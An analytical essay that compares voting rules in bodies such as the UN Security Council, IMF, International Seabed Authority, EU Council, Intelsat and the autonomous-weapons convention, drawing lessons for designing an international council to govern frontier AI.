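On the UN Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any decision that isn't purely procedural. The ten elected members can also block a proposal if seven of them refuse to support it, but together they hold only 2% of the voting power on the Shapley-Shubik index. In February 2022, 11 members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions about settling the dispute peacefully, and members have seldom applied the rule. The General Assembly, where no state has a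 veto, then passed a similar resolution by 141 votes to 5, but it could only recommend that Russia withdraw.

Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so the Security Council couldn't restrict them without their own government's consent, but it could act against a small country or an armed group that misused a model. The veto is meant to keep the strongest states inside the organisation and prevent the others from voting for a confrontation with one of them, and an AI treaty might share that purpose.

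A country's votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) depend mainly on its quota, a financial contribution based on the size and openness of its economy. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes. Changing the quotas or the founding articles takes 85%, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these changes alone, although the articles don't mention an American veto. Members raised the threshold for amendments from 80% to 85% in 1978 to preserve this veto, as the US share was shrinking to about a fifth.

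In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double the quotas and shift more than six percentage points of them towards emerging and underrepresented economies. The reform took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress took five years to approve it. The IMF kept lending in the meantime. A council on AI could likewise set a low threshold for daily decisions and a high one for changing the rules. But its voting weights might go out of date much faster, because a developer can lose its lead within a year, whereas economies change rank over decades. The country that led when the council began could then veto any change to the weights. The IMF also has money that borrowers need, which helps it enforce its conditions. An AI council would need something that developers want as much, such as access to chips.

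**The International Seabed Authority** regulates deep-sea mining beyond national waters. Its council has separate chambers for big consumers of the minerals, big investors in mining, big exporters and developing countries. Under the Authority's 1994 agreement, a majority of any chamber can block a decision. The first three chambers have four members each, so three investors can block a decision that the other 33 members support. An undecided chamber can't cause deadlock by abstaining, because the agreement doesn't require every chamber to vote in favour, although Forethought's overview says it does.

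The rule is reversed when a company applies to mine. If the Authority's technical commission recommends approval, the council can refuse only with two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, and if it doesn't decide in time, the approval stands. Two of the four investors can therefore prevent a refusal by denying it a majority in their chamber. Whether the four chambers obstruct or protect miners depends on which outcome is the default, and the same would be true for AI developers if the chambers were copied for AI.

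One small state also set the timetable. In 2021 Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people that sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The Authority missed the deadline. In 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits under American law, and the company applied to the US government instead. The lack of weighted voting does not fully explain why the US is absent from the Authority, though Forethought gives it as the reason. The 1994 agreement answered many American objections and guaranteed the world's largest economy a seat, but the Senate still hasn't ratified it.

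Deciding who belongs in which chamber is also difficult. Trade statistics show which countries import and export the most of a metal, but no comparable figures would settle which countries belong in a chamber that represents people exposed to AI accidents.

In the Council of the EU, national ministers pass most laws by a double majority of states and population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so the three largest can't stop a law by themselves. During the AI Act negotiations in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that makers of general-purpose models should face only codes of conduct they wrote themselves. The three countries had about 47% of the EU's people, more than the population needed to block the Act, but they were one state short.

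All 27 governments endorsed the final compromise in February 2024. By then, negotiators had reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable models, so the three may have got much of what they wanted without a vote. The double-majority rule made a deal likely, but countries with AI companies to protect still had influence.

The EU also has advantages that an AI council would lack. Its court can fine states that ignore EU law, and a government that loses a vote on one subject can expect to win on another. A council that dealt only with AI would have fewer subjects to bargain over.

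### Intelsat's 60-day rule

Governments founded Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposed AGI project, in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a network that served only rich countries.

Each country's votes in Intelsat depended on its expected use of the satellite system, which favoured the United States because it made the most international calls. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start, but the agreement's schedule gave it 61%. Only 61% fits the other rules, because newcomers could dilute the founders' votes by up to 17%. That would reduce 61% to 50.6%, but it would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%, less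 than the majority that the United States meant to keep.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5 percentage points on top of the US votes. The requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, but only for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches.

| Who votes with the United States | Points they add | Passes at first? | Passes after 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the European members | 30.5 | Yes | Yes |
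| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Only two of those three | Less than 8.5 | No | No |

The rule limited deadlock by weakening Europe's position. Europe could delay a launch but not prevent it, and after 60 days its bargaining power passed to three countries with far fewer votes. Japan, for example, could insist on a concession in return for casting the last vote Washington needed. The United States had a veto throughout because the other countries together held only 39% of the votes.

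It is hard to tell how much the 60-day rule affected decisions, because members made most of them unanimously. They may have agreed on the merits, or the Europeans may have settled early because they knew they would lose later. American power also came from COMSAT, a company Congress had created, which managed the whole system and had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed. Intelsat wasn't deadlocked, since it had that satellite in orbit by April 1965 and covered the globe by 1969.

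Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The agreement required new negotiations, and both sides expected Europe to have better technology by then. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40% and required COMSAT to give up the management by 1979. A decision now needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors regardless of their votes. The second option ended the American veto, because the United States now needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal.

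The later agreements also made it easier to set up regional satellite systems, which the earlier ones had ruled out. By then some Europeans had learned not to rely on the United States, which would launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if their owners didn't use them commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

Intelsat's example suggests that weaker partners may accept an unequal rule if it expires. That works less well for AGI, because the early decisions could matter most. A promise of equal treatment in nine years would do little to protect a country whose partner had built a decisive military advantage in three. The Soviet Union's rival to Intelsat stayed small, but China is a serious competitor in AI and would be outside the project at first. However, Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies'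 technology more now than it did then, so the allies could insist on a higher threshold that doesn't fall after 60 days.

### Consensus and autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Not all of them use AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Its parties last added a protocol in 2003.

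By autumn 2026 an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

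Under consensus, a state can block the discussion as well as the decision. The convention's review conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria and Panama, proposed to start negotiating rules. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings.

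Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. Some had refused the word "negotiate", so the text asks governments to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The group must work by consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a blog post based on The Guardian's report. The same few states can therefore block a binding treaty again in 2028.

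The talks continue, and the UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", but states deadlocked on the central question of whether to start binding negotiations, which most of them wanted. General laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no state has to accept specific limits on them without a new treaty, so opponents of negotiations could wait. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress.

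Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have also tried the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states voted in one of its main committees for a resolution that called for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by A News. The Assembly can convene negotiations that no single state can stop, though it can't impose a treaty on any state.

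In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, the UN General Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. But Russia never joined the treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it, then renounced its signature in 2019. Governments that wanted to ban landmines also moved negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, and wrote their own treaty in 1997. About 160 states belong to it, but China, Russia and the United States do not. Five European countries near Russia have recently withdrawn.

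A majority can get a treaty written, but the states that opposed it may stay out. Whether that is better than waiting for them depends on what the treaty bans. The landmine treaty did a lot of good even without the states that stayed out, because many of its members had used or made mines. A ban on training certain AI models would do much less without the two countries where most of that training happens.

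### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025, both limited to non-military uses. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, with no more than two from any country or employer, and the Assembly then voted on the whole list. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. This procedure makes it hard for a company or government to fill the panel with allies, but it gives the Secretary-General wide discretion over who serves.

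In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, objecting that the UN should not dictate AI governance. The panel could still start work because the Assembly decided by majority, whereas the weapons convention's consensus rule would have let that one vote block it. However, the panel must study an industry based largely in a country that opposed it, and it cannot demand test results.

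The AI panel publishes a yearly summary of the evidence, which must be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy. Governments don't have to approve its wording, whereas they approve the UN climate panel's summary line by line and by consensus. Their approval makes the climate findings harder for them to disown, but it also gives each government a chance to soften the wording. The AI panel can be blunter because it doesn't need this approval, but governments can also ignore its findings more easily.

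The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Participants don't vote. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarize the discussion, and participants can't deadlock over the summary because they don't have to agree on it. After the New York meeting, however, the co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments, which will give any government that dislikes a passage more reason to resist it.

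Neither body can permit, restrict or pause anything, but they could still help a council that had those powers. If governments that distrust each other accept the panel's account of what a model can do, they don't have to argue about that.

### How states come to have the rules they have

Consensus bodies may look ineffective because states use consensus for their hardest problems. Blake and Payton found that security organisations were much more likely than others to require unanimity. Banks and funds usually weighted their votes, and weighting was also more common when a major power was among the founders. Bodies with more founding members were less likely to require unanimity. For a body that dealt with neither security nor economics and had no major power among its founders, the estimated chance of a unanimity rule was about 50% with five founding members, 25% with 15 and close to zero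 with more than 40. Hooghe and Marks (2014) also link states giving up their vetoes to the difficulty of cooperating in a large group.

A simple comparison of the Council of the EU with the weapons convention can't isolate the effect of the voting rule, because EU members already had common courts, open borders and decades of cooperation when they gave up many of their vetoes. Russia and the United States might leave the convention if it adopted majority voting on autonomous weapons.

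The EU's freeze on the Russian central bank's assets shows how the same states acted under two voting rules. From 2022 the freeze depended on sanctions that all member states had to renew every six months, and Hungary repeatedly threatened to refuse. In December 2025 the other governments used an emergency article of the EU's treaties that requires only a double majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, and the assets stayed frozen. The members and the subject were the same, so the change of rule explains why objecting states could no longer block the freeze. The governments could make this change only because every member had already ratified a treaty that contained the emergency article.

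Records of existing organisations also leave out organisations that states tried and failed to create. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with no veto to protect a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet and expected to be outvoted, so it refused. The plan is therefore missing from data on how well majority voting works, although it may be the closest precedent for an international body with power over frontier AI.

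If a few countries founded a council to control dangerous AI and followed the usual pattern, they would probably each have a veto. If the United States supplied most of the money and technology, it would probably demand extra votes as well. States have given up vetoes more readily when the subject was narrow. In the nineteenth century, international unions for technical matters such as telegraphs and post began to use majority voting while diplomats elsewhere still insisted on unanimity. Forethought attributes this to the unions' limited authority and to the technical experts who ran them. Governments might similarly accept majority votes on how to test an AI model before they accept them on whether to stop one.
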